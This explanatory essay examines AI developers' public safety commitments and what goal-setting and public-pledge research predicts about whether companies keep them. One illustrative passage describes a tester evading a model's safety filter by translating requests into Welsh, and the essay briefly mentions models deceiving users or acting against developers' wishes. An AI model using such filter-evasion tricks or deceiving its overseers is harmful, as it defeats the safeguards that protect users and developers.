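# Public AI safety commitments and the psychology of goal setting: what research on goals, public pledges and the goal gradient predicts

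## What do AI developers promise about safety, and what would keeping a promise mean?

Public AI safety commitments are statements by companies that build advanced AI systems about how they will limit the harm those systems could do. Such harm includes helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons and acting against the developers' wishes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which train the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have all made such commitments, as has Nvidia, which designs many of the chips the models run on. Most of the commitments concern frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The companies largely set these goals themselves and mostly report on their own performance.

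Whether such a statement changes what a company does is partly a question about psychology. Since the 1930s, psychologists have run experiments on goals, meaning results or standards that a person or organisation aims to reach, often by a set date. They have tested whether people do better with a specific target, whether telling an audience about a plan makes a person more likely to carry it out, and whether effort rises as the finish gets closer, a pattern known as the goal gradient. Most of this work studied individuals doing countable tasks, such as solving anagrams or collecting stamps on a café loyalty card. A promise by a company with thousands of employees to keep its models safe is very different. How far the findings apply depends first on what the company has promised, and the promises vary widely.

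### Four kinds of statement

A statement of principle describes how AI or its makers should be, without requiring anyone to do anything specific. A recent example is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, published in December 2026 after confidential talks with people from AI companies, governments and universities. One of them is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" (quoted in ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). It would be hard to say when a company stopped meeting that standard, or which document would prove it. The drafters did not intend such a test. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles do not attempt to prescribe a regulatory system and offers them as values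 and limits for judging choices.

A public goal is a target that a company publicly says it will try to reach, without presenting it as binding. Six developers set one on 3 December 2026, when the White House released a list of dates it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Under the last item of the list, set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company will "aim to hold a meeting" of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Because this goal specifies an event and a date, each company will at least know in February whether it succeeded.

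The other four lines don't use the word "aim". Under one of them, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. This is a hard commitment, a promise to do or refrain from something that the company presents as binding on itself. A company that misses this deadline will have broken its promise. The February date for its board committee to meet is only a target.

The promises are hard because of their wording, regardless of whether a company would face consequences for breaking them, and it may face none. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, would follow a missed one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that President Trump called the agreement behind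 the dates "morally binding". The White House, not the companies, published the list, which leaves a company some room to argue later that it had promised less.

A conditional commitment applies only if a stated event occurs. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Anthropic had already promised in 2023 to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Even if such a promise is firmly worded, a company keeps it by doing nothing until the event occurs, so an outsider learns very little from years of perfect compliance. When the event does occur, the company itself is usually responsible for declaring it.

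Real documents mix these kinds, and a statement can change from one kind to another. For example, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the agreement that the six developers signed in September 2026 said that companies training frontier models should establish four layers of controls and audits. Without dates, "should" is close to a statement of principle. Two months later, the companies and the White House added dates, and most of the agreement became hard commitments.

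### The main occasions

Five occasions account for most of the promises that people argue about.

- 21 July 2023, the White House commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) describes. Eight more companies joined on 12 September.
- September to December 2023, the first company safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and on what it will do about them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December.
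- 21 May 2024, the Seoul commitments. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised, among other things, to publish safety frameworks of their own.
- 29 September 2026, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short text on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Many reports call it by its other name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
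- 4 December 2026, the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together at the Scottish estate of that name in September, and the Ditchley Foundation developed the text with the participants afterwards.

The two White House agreements look alike, but the administrations behind them had different plans for what would come next. In 2023 the Biden administration was already drafting an executive order, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action". In 2026 Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found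 no announced means of enforcement and noted that Trump still opposed federal legislation. If no law is on its way, any force a promise has must come from the company that made it and the people who heard it, so the psychology of goals and public pledges matters more.

### Made, reported as kept, kept, and useful

When people discuss whether a commitment "worked", they can easily confuse four outcomes: a company makes a promise, it reports that it has kept the promise, it keeps the promise, and the risk goes down. Any of the first three can happen without the next.

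Suppose that a developer called Alder announces in January that outside experts will test each of its new models for dangerous biological knowledge before release. Alder releases five models that year. The experts test four of them before release, but the fifth goes on sale in August, and the experts receive it in September and finish testing it by December. Alder then writes in its December safety report, "External experts have tested all our models," which is true even though Alder did not keep its promise.

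Alder kept four-fifths of its promise, but the public was about as safe as before. The experts had three days with each model, which was too short to find much, and they found nothing. Alder would have released the same models on the same dates without them.

Conversely, if Alder had dropped the outside testing in March and spent the money on a good filter that stops its models from answering questions about making pathogens more dangerous, it would have broken its promise but probably lowered the risk.

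The evidence an outsider needs gets harder to find with each step. Anyone with a web browser can check that Alder made the promise and later reported success. Checking whether Alder kept it requires the release dates and the dates when the testers got access, some of which are held inside the company. Checking whether the promise lowered the risk requires knowing what Alder would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. Scoring companies on what they have published is therefore easier, but such a score relies heavily on self-reports, which are statements of success or failure by the party that set the goal.

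It can be hard to tell whether a company has made a promise at all. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the "signatories" of the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement names people from these companies only as participants who contributed to the principles, and quotes an OpenAI executive who "welcomes" the principles. Neither contributing to a text nor welcoming it is a promise to follow it, so it is unclear from the announcement alone whether any company has promised anything.

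The auditor deadline, by contrast, is a clear promise and easy to keep, but keeping it is only loosely linked to lower risk. A company can meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. As Stan points out, nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work, and the risk falls only if an auditor finds a fault and the company then repairs it. Another item due on the same day is a published roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls, which is itself a set of further promises.

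### Two meanings of "commitment"

Psychologists and policy people use the word "commitment" for different things. In research on goals, it usually means goal commitment, which is how determined a person is to reach a goal. This doesn't require an audience, so someone who trains for a marathon every morning and tells nobody has strong goal commitment. In talk about AI policy, a commitment is nearly always a public commitment, a goal or promise that a company states to an audience that can later compare it with what the company did. Someone who tells friends they will run a marathon but never trains has made a public commitment with almost no goal commitment.

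A study that finds committed people perform better may have measured only determination, in which case it is not evidence that pledges work. To show that pledges work, researchers would need evidence that stating a goal in public makes people more determined to reach it, or changes their behaviour in some other way, such as by making them fear embarrassment. They have tested this separately.

It is unclear what determination would mean for a company, since its chief executive and its safety team may both be determined but want different things. The nearest equivalent is probably what the company spends, whom it hires, and what it is willing to delay. We can learn little about these from a signature. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the September accord and stressed that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as though the work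 were finished. All six companies made the same public commitment that day, so a reader of the document could not tell which of them meant to do the most.

### How to read the numbers

Psychologists report their results in a few standard terms, which a small invented example can explain. Suppose a researcher gives 100 people ten minutes to solve anagrams. Half of them, chosen at random, get a specific target and the other half hear only "do your best". The people with a target solve 23 on average and the others solve 20. Is a difference of three anagrams large? It depends on how much people vary anyway. The usual measure of that is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group's average. Say it is 6 in both groups. The effect size, written d, is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations:

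d = (23 − 20) / 6 = 0.5

By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even at 0.5, the two groups' scores overlap a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a target solves more anagrams than a randomly chosen person without one about 64 times in 100.

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies of the same question. Suppose four equally large experiments on targets find effect sizes of 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. The pooled effect is their average, 0.35. (When studies differ in size, the larger ones normally count for more.) Suppose also that the first two experiments used simple tasks, like anagrams, and the other two used complicated ones, like running a simulated business. The average effect is then 0.6 for simple tasks and 0.1 for complicated ones. Task complexity is a moderator here, a condition that makes an effect stronger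 or weaker. Two experiments of each type would be weak evidence of a moderator, since they may differ in other ways too, but real meta-analyses can draw on dozens of experiments.

The overall figure of 0.35 isn't accurate for either type of task. For a complicated job, 0.1 is a better starting estimate of a target's effect. None of the four experiments studied the effect of a target on a company.

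## When does setting a goal improve performance?

Most of the evidence on when goals improve performance comes from research on goal-setting theory, which the psychologist Edwin Locke proposed in the 1960s and later developed with Gary Latham. Its two main claims are that people who accept a hard goal perform better than people with an easy one, and that people with a specific, hard goal perform better than people told only to do their best. For example, "cut seven seconds off your time for this hill" is a specific goal, while "run it as well as you can" lets the runner decide at the top what counts as running well.

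In 1981 Locke, Latham and two colleagues reviewed the existing studies and counted how many supported the theory. The claim about hard goals held in 84% of them, and the claim about specific, hard goals in 96%. Mento, Steel and Karren (1987), in *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*, pointed out that this kind of tally can't show how big an effect is, so goals could help nearly everywhere but only very little.

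### What a goal does to the person who has it

Locke and Latham explain the effect by four mechanisms. Suppose a tester at an AI company has until Friday to find 20 ways around a model's safety filter. The goal directs her attention, so she works on the filter instead of her email. It raises her effort. It also makes her persist. If she had only been trying to do her best, she would have been satisfied with 12 successes, but now she needs eight more. Finally, it leads her to look for new strategies, such as translating her requests into Welsh when rephrasing them stops working.

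Attention, effort and persistence improve performance on almost any task that a person already knows how to do. Someone who assembles parts faster and for longer will assemble more of them. Searching for a strategy helps only if the person can find a good one, so the theory predicts that goals will produce smaller gains on complicated work. This matters a lot for AI safety, where much of the work is finding out what to do.

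### How large is the effect?

Mento and colleagues pooled studies from 1966 to 1984. Thirty years later, *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) pooled a larger set, chosen by stricter criteria. It included only randomised trials, and its main estimate used only trials in which the goal was the sole difference between the groups. The search found 141 papers, with 384 separate tests and 16,523 participants.

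| Comparison | Pooled by | Evidence | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard goal against easy goal | Mento and colleagues | 70 studies | 0.58 |
| Specific, hard goal against a vague goal or none | Mento and colleagues | 49 studies | 0.44 |
| The same, laboratory studies only | Mento and colleagues | 26 studies | 0.57 |
| The same, field studies only | Mento and colleagues | 23 studies | 0.35 |
| Any set goal against a vague goal or none | Epton and colleagues | 384 tests | 0.34 |
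| The same, hard goals only | Epton and colleagues | 127 tests | 0.45 |

Mento and colleagues proposed the 1987 results for "the lofty status of a scientific law of nature". They translated the effect size of 0.44 into a productivity gain of 8.88%, which amounts to assuming that the standard deviation of workers' output is a fifth of the average. This may be roughly right for typing or sewing, but it has no clear meaning for keeping a model safe.

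The estimate of 0.34 is more believable. In the anagram experiment described earlier, it would mean that people with a target solve about 22 anagrams instead of 20. Earlier meta-analyses of specific goals had put the effect between 0.42 and 0.56, but most included correlational studies, in which able or determined people may have had harder goals. Epton and colleagues left those studies out, included unpublished theses, and counted an effect as zero when a paper reported it as non-significant without giving numbers.

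The results behind both averages vary widely. An early thesis, *A meta-analysis of the goal-setting/performance literature*, tested sixteen hypotheses drawn from Locke's theory and found strong support for it, but also large differences between studies, especially between experiments. In the 2017 data, about two-thirds of the variation between results was due to something other than chance.

Difficulty is one of the clearer moderators. Epton and colleagues found an effect of 0.45 for hard goals and 0.25 for both easy and moderate ones. They counted a goal as hard if it lay at least one standard deviation above what people normally achieved or, where they lacked the data to work that out, if fewer than 15% of participants reached it. So the goals that improve performance most are goals that most people miss. Outsiders will usually judge a company that announces its goals on whether it hit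 them, not on how much it improved by trying, which gives it a reason to choose easier goals even though they work less well.

### Commitment

Researchers have had surprising trouble showing that goal commitment moderates the effect of goals on performance, even though it looks like the most obvious moderator, since a goal that nobody intends to reach shouldn't change anything. Tubbs (1993), in *Commitment as a Moderator of the Goal-Performance Relation*, reported that attempts to confirm the moderating effect had generally failed, and argued from three new studies that it holds for only one of three closely related concepts that people had been treating as one. Donovan and Radosevich (1998), in *The moderating role of goal commitment on the goal difficulty performance relationship*, then pooled the evidence and found that the interaction between commitment and difficulty, meaning the extent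 to which hard goals work better on committed people, explained less than 3% of the variation in performance.

Even a figure that small is compatible with a large difference. Suppose a hard goal has an effect of 0.8 on the committed half of a group and only 0.2 on the other half. Commitment then makes the goal four times as effective, but the difference between the halves explains only about 2% of the variation in the whole group's scores, because scores vary so much for other reasons.

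Volunteers in a short laboratory task have little reason to reject the goal that the experimenter gives them, so these experiments may include few uncommitted people to compare with the rest. Companies that sign a pledge under political pressure probably vary much more in how committed they are. The experiments may therefore understate how much commitment matters for companies. Klein and colleagues (1999) pooled 83 samples in *Goal commitment and the goal-setting process* and still described confusion among psychologists about the role of commitment.

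There is only thin evidence that people are more committed to goals they chose themselves, an effect that would help AI developers keep their pledges. Mento and colleagues found six experiments, with 267 people in total, that compared goals of equal difficulty. People who had helped to set their goal did slightly better overall than those who had been given one (d = 0.20), but they did worse in two of the six experiments, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. Epton and colleagues found no difference between goals that people set for themselves, goals that someone else set and goals that the two agreed on. They suggest that people may set themselves poor-quality goals, which would cancel out any gain in motivation.

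### Feedback

According to goal-setting theory, people need to know how far they are from a goal in order to adjust their effort. Someone trying to cut a household's energy use by a fifth can't tell whether to do more without reading the meter. Mento and colleagues found three experiments, one of them on household energy, that gave everyone a specific, hard goal but gave only some of them feedback. Adding feedback improved performance with an effect size of 0.87, but the experiments had only 170 participants in total, and two other early meta-analyses put the effect at about 0.6.

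Newer evidence is much less encouraging. Epton and colleagues pooled 25 tests comparing people who had both a goal and feedback with people who had neither, and found an effect of 0.01. The plausible range, from −0.27 to 0.29, is wide but hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.6 or more for feedback alone. Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis of feedback of all kinds also found that feedback improved performance on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases.

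Goals seemed to work better when another person monitored the behaviour or its result without telling the participant how it was going. The effect was about 0.6 larger in these tests. This is only weak evidence for using outside auditors, because just 22 tests had this feature and the researchers examined dozens of possible moderators, some of which would look important by chance.

### When a goal is too hard

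According to goal-setting theory, raising a goal improves performance only up to the limit of a person's ability, and performance falls if the person stops being committed to the goal. This is why a company shouldn't promise perfection. Suppose a worker makes 20 parts an hour without a goal and could make 30 at most. With a goal of 25 she makes 25, and with a goal of 30 she may make 30. With a goal of 40 she still makes at most 30, if she keeps trying. If she decides after an hour that 40 is absurd and stops caring about it, she goes back to 20, or lower if the experience has discouraged her.

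Researchers know less about the falling part of this curve than about the rising part. Nearly all the "hard" goals in the 2017 meta-analysis were within reach for at least some people, and only 10 of the 384 tests used goals the researchers considered improbable, too few to analyse. *Effect of goal difficulty, goal specificity and duration of practice time intervals* (Bar-Eli, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 1997) examined the question directly by testing muscular endurance among high-school students. Epton and colleagues cite work by Bar-Eli's group as evidence that improbable goals may reduce achievement, but they also cite a study in which such goals seemed to help motivation. The role of ability is not fully settled either. In *Goal Setting and Physical Task Performance*, a Virginia Tech thesis with 184 laboratory participants, the effect of a goal did not depend on the combination of skill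 and difficulty in the way the theory had suggested.

*Calibrating Ambition* (2025) registers a trial that may provide better evidence. Students, who often set themselves goals that are too ambitious, will test a structured way of setting realistic ones. The trial is due to end in June 2029.

Some safety goals are probably beyond anyone's present ability. For example, no one yet knows how to build a model that will never deceive a user. If a developer promises one, its engineers know this, and they may treat the promise as a slogan and carry on as before.

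### Complicated work and learning goals

In a 1987 meta-analysis, Robert Wood, Anthony Mento and Locke found that goals had an effect of 0.69 on simple tasks, 0.50 on moderately complex ones and 0.48 on highly complex ones. Epton and colleagues used the same scale of complexity, which runs from 1 for pressing a button quickly, through 3 for anagrams, to 7 for science and engineering, and found effects of 0.26, 0.22 and 0.22. They concluded that complexity makes no reliable difference to the effect of goals, and noted that the 1987 team had never tested whether its differences could be due to chance.

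In both sets of figures, goals seem to have some effect on complex tasks, though the more recent estimate is small. The average task in the 2017 data scored 3.6, a little above anagrams, so even this estimate draws little on work that resembles AI safety research.

People can set a learning goal for work they don't yet know how to do. A learning goal names something to find out, such as "develop five methods of detecting deceptive answers and compare them by March", while a performance goal names a result, such as "cut the model's deceptive answers by 90%". Both are specific and can be hard, but a team with the performance goal feels pressure to start reducing the number at once, so it may put all its effort into the first method that seems to work. If the method is poor, that effort is wasted. A team with the learning goal must look at several methods before it relies on any of them. By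 2006 Locke and Latham were themselves recommending a learning goal when a task is too complex for a person's present ability.

*Stage of task learning as a moderator of the goal-performance relationship* (1989) fits this account, although it did not compare those two kinds of goal. In the study, specific, hard goals led to better performance than "do your best" when people received them in the middle stages of learning, while they were settling on their strategies. A target may not help someone much while they are still working out what the task involves.

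Creative work could be another exception. *SMART goals are no more effective for creative performance than do-your-best goals* (2024) tested the kind of goal many managers learn to set, one that is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. People given these goals did no better on creative tasks than people told to do their best or people given open goals that invited them to explore. The researchers registered the study in advance, so they are less likely to have picked this result from many. One null result isn't proof, but it may apply to safety research, because inventing a new safety technique is closer to a creative task than to assembling parts.

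### Goals for the work and goals for the result

A company can promise to do certain work, such as running a set of tests, or to reach a certain result, such as a lower rate of harmful answers. *Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (Clark, Gill and colleagues, 2017) reports field experiments on both types of goal with nearly 4,000 students. Students in one experiment set a goal for their course grade, and students in the other set a goal for the number of online practice exams they would complete. Each experiment had a randomly chosen comparison group that set no goal. Students who set a goal for practice exams completed more of them and did better in the course. Goals for grades had a small positive effect on grades.

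Clark and colleagues explain this with two well-known tendencies. People give too much weight to the present, and they mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. In September a free evening seems worth more to a student than a slightly better grade in December. If her goal is to complete two practice exams this week, taking the evening off means falling short within days, which feels like a loss. If her goal is a grade, any loss is months away and depends partly on which questions come up.

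This explanation relies on people treating a goal as a line between success and loss, an idea that Heath and colleagues tested in 1999. Their work has held up fairly well. *Goals as Reference Points*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists a successful 2024 replication by Au and Feldman, who found, among other things, that people were more willing to exert effort for near goals than for distant ones.

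Clark and colleagues ran two separate experiments, so the comparison between types of goal is weaker than the comparison within each experiment. Epton and colleagues found no overall difference between goals for behaviour and goals for outcomes. However, the effect was larger when the goal named the thing that the researcher later measured (0.37) than when the two were only indirectly related (0.18), as when people aimed to resist certain foods and the researcher measured their body weight.

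The findings make sense if a goal mostly improves the thing it names, and improves other things only as far as they depend on it. Practice exams are a well-tested way to improve grades, so setting a goal for practice exams led students to do more of them and get better grades. Few methods in safety work are as reliable. A promise to run more tests will probably lead to more tests, but how much safer the model becomes depends on whether those tests catch the dangerous behaviour and whether anyone acts on the results.

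### Competing goals

People at work usually have several goals at once, and these can conflict. Take Alder, the invented developer from the previous section. Its safety team aims to test each model for six weeks, and its product team aims to release the next one on 1 June. If training finishes in mid-May, Alder can't meet both goals. The release date is just as specific as the testing goal, and it works through the same four mechanisms. It directs attention, effort and persistence towards shipping the model, and it gives people a motive to find ways of shortening the tests.

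The experiments provide very little evidence about competing goals. Participants in the 2017 data had an average of 1.35 goals each, so most had only one. Having more goals didn't weaken the effect, but those goals may not have conflicted, and a student given ten minutes and a page of anagrams has nothing else to do. Another condition in goal-setting theory is that people have the time and means to pursue the goal. Epton and colleagues looked for trials that had deliberately varied these resources and found none. This condition is probably the most important one for a company racing its competitors, and it is the least studied in the trials.

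### What the experiments leave out

In the 2017 meta-analysis, 67% of the tests were done on university students. About half the tests used mental tasks, such as finishing a maze in a set number of moves, 22% used sport, and 7% used production tasks, such as building Lego models. Researchers measured the results about two weeks after the goal was set, on average, and no trial showed whether the effect lasts beyond a year. Many AI safety commitments, however, are meant to last for several years and many generations of models.

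The student samples may understate the effect of goals. Effects were smaller among students than in the general population, and larger in the 30 tests set in workplaces. But those 30 tests mostly covered jobs with countable output. In a typical experiment, the researcher also chose the goal and measured the result, so a participant gained nothing by redefining success. An AI developer that sets its own goal and measures its own result can meet the goal by changing the measure. Goals can have other harmful side effects as well.

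Publication bias is another concern. Smaller studies in the 2017 set reported larger effects, as would happen if researchers had not published small studies with disappointing results. Most of the tests were small, with an average of about 43 people each. When Epton and colleagues kept only studies with at least 35 people in each group, 69 remained, and the estimate rose slightly to 0.38. Publication bias therefore seems unlikely to account for the whole effect. The reporting was also poor. For 98% of the tests, the researchers did not describe how they had randomised people.

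There is good evidence that a specific and fairly hard goal makes an individual do somewhat better, for a few weeks, at a task with a clear score. Outside those conditions, the theory is useful for raising reasonable questions about a pledge, but its numbers are at best a rough guide.

### Two pledges

Suppose a developer adopts the Dumfries House principle that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design". For its staff, this works much like being told to "do your best". It sets no level of honesty to reach, so an engineer can't check partway through the year whether the company is on course. The task is as complex as any in the experiments, and when the principle conflicts with a release date, only the date is specific enough for staff to tell whether they have met it. Some staff may care deeply about honesty, but they would probably have done so without the principle. Goal-setting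 theory gives little reason to expect the principle to change what the company does.

The promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 meets almost every condition much better. It is specific, and everyone will know whether each company has kept it. All six developers have the money and staff to keep it, and signing a contract hardly interferes with a product launch. The theory predicts that most or all of them will hire an auditor in time.

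But this goal is easy, and easy goals have weaker effects. Some of the six might have hired an auditor anyway. The goal is also to hire an auditor rather than to reduce risk, so the finding about indirectly related results suggests that it will increase hiring of auditors more than it improves safety.

A promise not to release the next model until the company has fixed every serious fault the auditor reports would be harder to meet and would address the risk much more directly. It would also be specific, provided that the auditor, not the company, decided which faults were serious. Sooner or later, though, it would conflict with a planned release date. We can't predict from the laboratory experiments which goal a company would put first, because almost none of their participants had a product to release.

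## Does announcing a goal make it more likely to be reached?

A goal can change what someone does even if nobody else knows about it. AI developers make their safety commitments in public, so the effect of an audience also matters. Most people assume that an audience helps, and much of the research supports this, although the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. In some conditions, telling people about a plan seems to make it less likely to be carried out.

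### Why an audience might help

The psychologist Robert Cialdini attributes the benefit of announcing a goal to people's wish to be consistent. A scientist who tells her colleagues that she will write two papers this year commits herself to a self-image, such as "I am a productive person", and then acts in line with it. This consistency pressure is stronger when others heard the statement, but it could last even if her colleagues forget what she said, because it works partly through how she sees herself. Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009), in *When Intentions Go Public*, cite evidence that public commitments have more effect on people with a greater need for consistency.

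Their second explanation is accountability. The scientist may expect her colleagues to ask about the papers in December, and she doesn't want to explain why there are none. How much this matters depends on the audience, such as how powerful and competent it is, and on whether she expects to have to justify herself.

If public pledges work mainly through consistency pressure, a press release might be enough to change a company's behaviour. If they work mainly through accountability, the press release will matter only if someone the company cares about is likely to check later whether it kept its pledge.

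### Public and private goals compared

The broadest comparison comes from the 2017 meta-analysis of goal-setting trials by Epton and colleagues. They found that the effect of a goal was about 0.41 larger in tests where people set it publicly, which is more than the average effect of having a goal at all (0.34). But they were comparing 58 tests that used public goals with 197 that did not, and those tests may have differed in other ways. Effects were also larger when a group shared the goal and when people set it face to face. Both of these probably go together with setting goals in public, so the comparison can't show which of the three made the difference.

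Other results in the same data are less encouraging. A behavioural contract is a formal kind of pledge, a written goal that another person witnesses. In 21 tests with 791 participants, people who had both a goal and a contract did hardly better than people who had neither (d = 0.11, plausible range −0.09 to 0.30). In another 27 tests, researchers combined a goal with an attempt to strengthen people's commitment to it. The effect was 0.20, smaller than the average for goals alone.

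There is better evidence that reporting progress helps. A 2016 meta-analysis pooled 138 studies in which researchers prompted people to track their progress, mostly on health goals such as walking more or lowering their blood pressure. The prompts had an effect size of 0.40 on whether people reached their goals. The effect was 0.55 when people tracked their progress in public and 0.47 when they reported it to someone, but only 0.19 when they kept it to themselves. The researchers suggest that tracking helps partly because people often avoid finding out how they are doing. Having to report makes it harder to do this, for example by not opening bank statements when overspending.

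These figures also come from comparing different studies, and some participants may just have wanted to please the experimenter. The better-designed studies generally found smaller effects. The pattern also depended on what people tracked. Tracking a behaviour changed that behaviour (0.79) but had little effect on the outcome it was meant to improve (0.14), while tracking an outcome improved it (0.62). Goals similarly improve mostly the thing they name.

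### The listener's status

Howard Klein, a management professor at Ohio State University, and three colleagues tested whether it matters who hears about a goal in four studies, published in *When goals are known* (2020). The studies had 890 participants in total, according to *#413*, Florida Tech's short summary of the research.

Ohio State University's *Share your goals* (2019) describes one of the experiments. The researchers had 171 students move an on-screen slider to the number 50 as many times as they could, then write down a goal for a second round. A lab assistant looked at the goals of two groups. For one group, he wore a suit and introduced himself as a doctoral-level student and an expert on the topic. For the other, he wore casual clothes and said he attended a local community college and worked part time at the business school. A third group showed their goals to nobody.

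Students who showed their goals to the man in the suit did better than the other two groups. Those who showed them to the man in casual clothes did no better than those who kept theirs private. A similar experiment suggested that this was because students cared more about what the high-status assistant thought of them. Those who cared more were more committed to their goals and more likely to reach them.

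The remaining two studies looked at goals that mattered more to the participants. Among 292 students who set challenging grade goals at the start of a semester, those who told someone of higher status were more likely to get the grade than those who told someone of lower status. In a survey of working adults, people were more committed to career goals that they had shared with someone of higher status, though people who are already committed to a goal may also be more willing to share it with such a person.

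The slider experiment fits accountability better than consistency pressure. Both groups that showed their goals to someone had also written them down. If writing down a goal and showing it were enough to create consistency pressure, showing it to the man in casual clothes should have helped too.

### Higher goals, same performance

The cleanest test of publishing a goal gave a disappointing result. *Gender Differences in Private and Public Goal Setting* (Brandts, El Baroudi and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment with 635 first-year students in Amsterdam. Each student had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as possible. Each problem showed two grids of 100 numbers, and the student had to add together the highest number from each grid. Some students set no goal, some set a private one, and some set one that would later appear next to their name on a shared screen. Everyone's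 score appeared there with their name, so the two groups with goals differed only in whether classmates would see the goal.

| | Private goal | Public goal |
|---|---|---|
| Average goal | 18.0 | 23.3 |
| Average score, men | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Average score, women | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| Score as a share of the goal, men | 57% | 39% |
| Score as a share of the goal, women | 67% | 43% |

Students with public goals aimed higher, even though the instructions had told everyone that most students like them got between 9 and 17 right. But men did equally well whether or not their goals were public, and women did slightly worse with public goals.

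The results are not very firm. Chance alone would produce a drop this large in women's scores about one time in twelve. The goals rose clearly in a lecture hall in 2019 but not in an online class in 2020. Neither type of goal clearly improved scores compared with having no goal, so the task may have been poorly suited to detecting any benefit. Still, the experiment gives no sign that publishing a goal improves performance when the result will be public anyway.

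The study also shows how a success rate can mislead. The men with public goals solved just as many problems as the men with private ones, but they reached a much smaller share of their goals because their goals were higher. A developer that misses an ambitious public target by a wide margin may have done as much work as it would have with a modest private one.

### When being noticed is enough

Gollwitzer and colleagues found that announcing a goal can do harm when the goal is tied to an identity the person wants, such as being a scientist or a good parent. Their explanation draws on self-completion theory, which Robert Wicklund and Peter Gollwitzer set out in 1982. In this theory, someone committed to an identity collects signs of having it. An aspiring scientist might give lectures, learn to program or describe herself as someone who makes discoveries. If she has too few signs, she feels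 incomplete and tries to get more, and each one counts for more when other people notice it.

An announced intention can be one of these signs. When a law student tells others that he will read law journals every week, and they take notice, he already feels a little more like a lawyer and has less need to read the journals. Scientific American's *Should you tell Facebook about your resolutions?* gives the example of someone who tells friends about a plan to run a marathon and posts training updates. The friends come to see that person as a marathon runner, which can feel like progress before the training has started.

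In both Cialdini's account and self-completion theory, announcing a plan changes how people see themselves. Cialdini argues that a scientist who now sees herself as productive has to live up to that image. According to self-completion theory, seeing herself as productive was part of her goal, so the announcement gives her some of what she wanted before she has written anything.

Gollwitzer and colleagues tested their explanation in four experiments with 168 students at German universities. In each one, an experimenter or a group took notice of some students' intentions but not others'.

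| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Intention noticed | Not noticed | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 49 psychology students | Days in the next week on which they acted on the intention | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.60 |
| 2: 32 law students | Minutes spent on practice cases | 41.5 | 45.7 | 1.10 |
| 3: 63 psychology students, result for aspiring clinical psychologists | Minutes spent watching a therapy session | 29.5 | 34.2 | 0.68 |
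| 4: 24 law students | How much they felt like a jurist, marked on a line | 4.2 | 3.1 | not given |

In the first experiment, students wrote down their two most important study plans for the week, such as doing more statistics. The experimenter either read the page in front of them or told them that it was in the questionnaire by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, the students wrote down the same two plans again and reported the days on which they had acted on them. Gollwitzer and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the students' own reports was a weakness. It could also have biased the comparison, because a student who believed her page had been thrown away could remember an easier plan than the one she had written and not expect anyone to notice.

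The second experiment avoided this problem by timing the students. All of them were highly committed to becoming successful lawyers, and they rated how strongly they intended to make the best use of educational opportunities in law. The experimenter either checked the answer with the student or had the student drop the anonymous questionnaire in a box. She then gave students up to 45 minutes to work on criminal law cases, which she presented as an unrelated task, and told them they could stop whenever they liked. Students whose answers she had checked stopped about four minutes earlier than the others. The effect size was large (1.10) for a difference of 9% because nearly everyone worked for almost the full time, and effect size measures a difference relative to the variation between students.

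The third experiment tested whether the effect depends on wanting the identity. Students stated how much they intended to watch recordings of therapy sessions, and later got the chance to watch one for up to 40 minutes. Whether the experimenter noticed their intention made no difference to students who wanted to go into other fields of psychology, or to aspiring clinical psychologists with a weak commitment, meaning those who were not very willing to change universities for better training. Aspiring clinical psychologists with a strong commitment watched for 39 minutes if their intention went unnoticed, but for only 28 if the experimenter noticed it. This is the most important finding for companies that care about safety, because it suggests that the harm falls on the people who care most. But the comparison included only 13 students, and its effect size of 2.96 is too large to believe as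 a general estimate.

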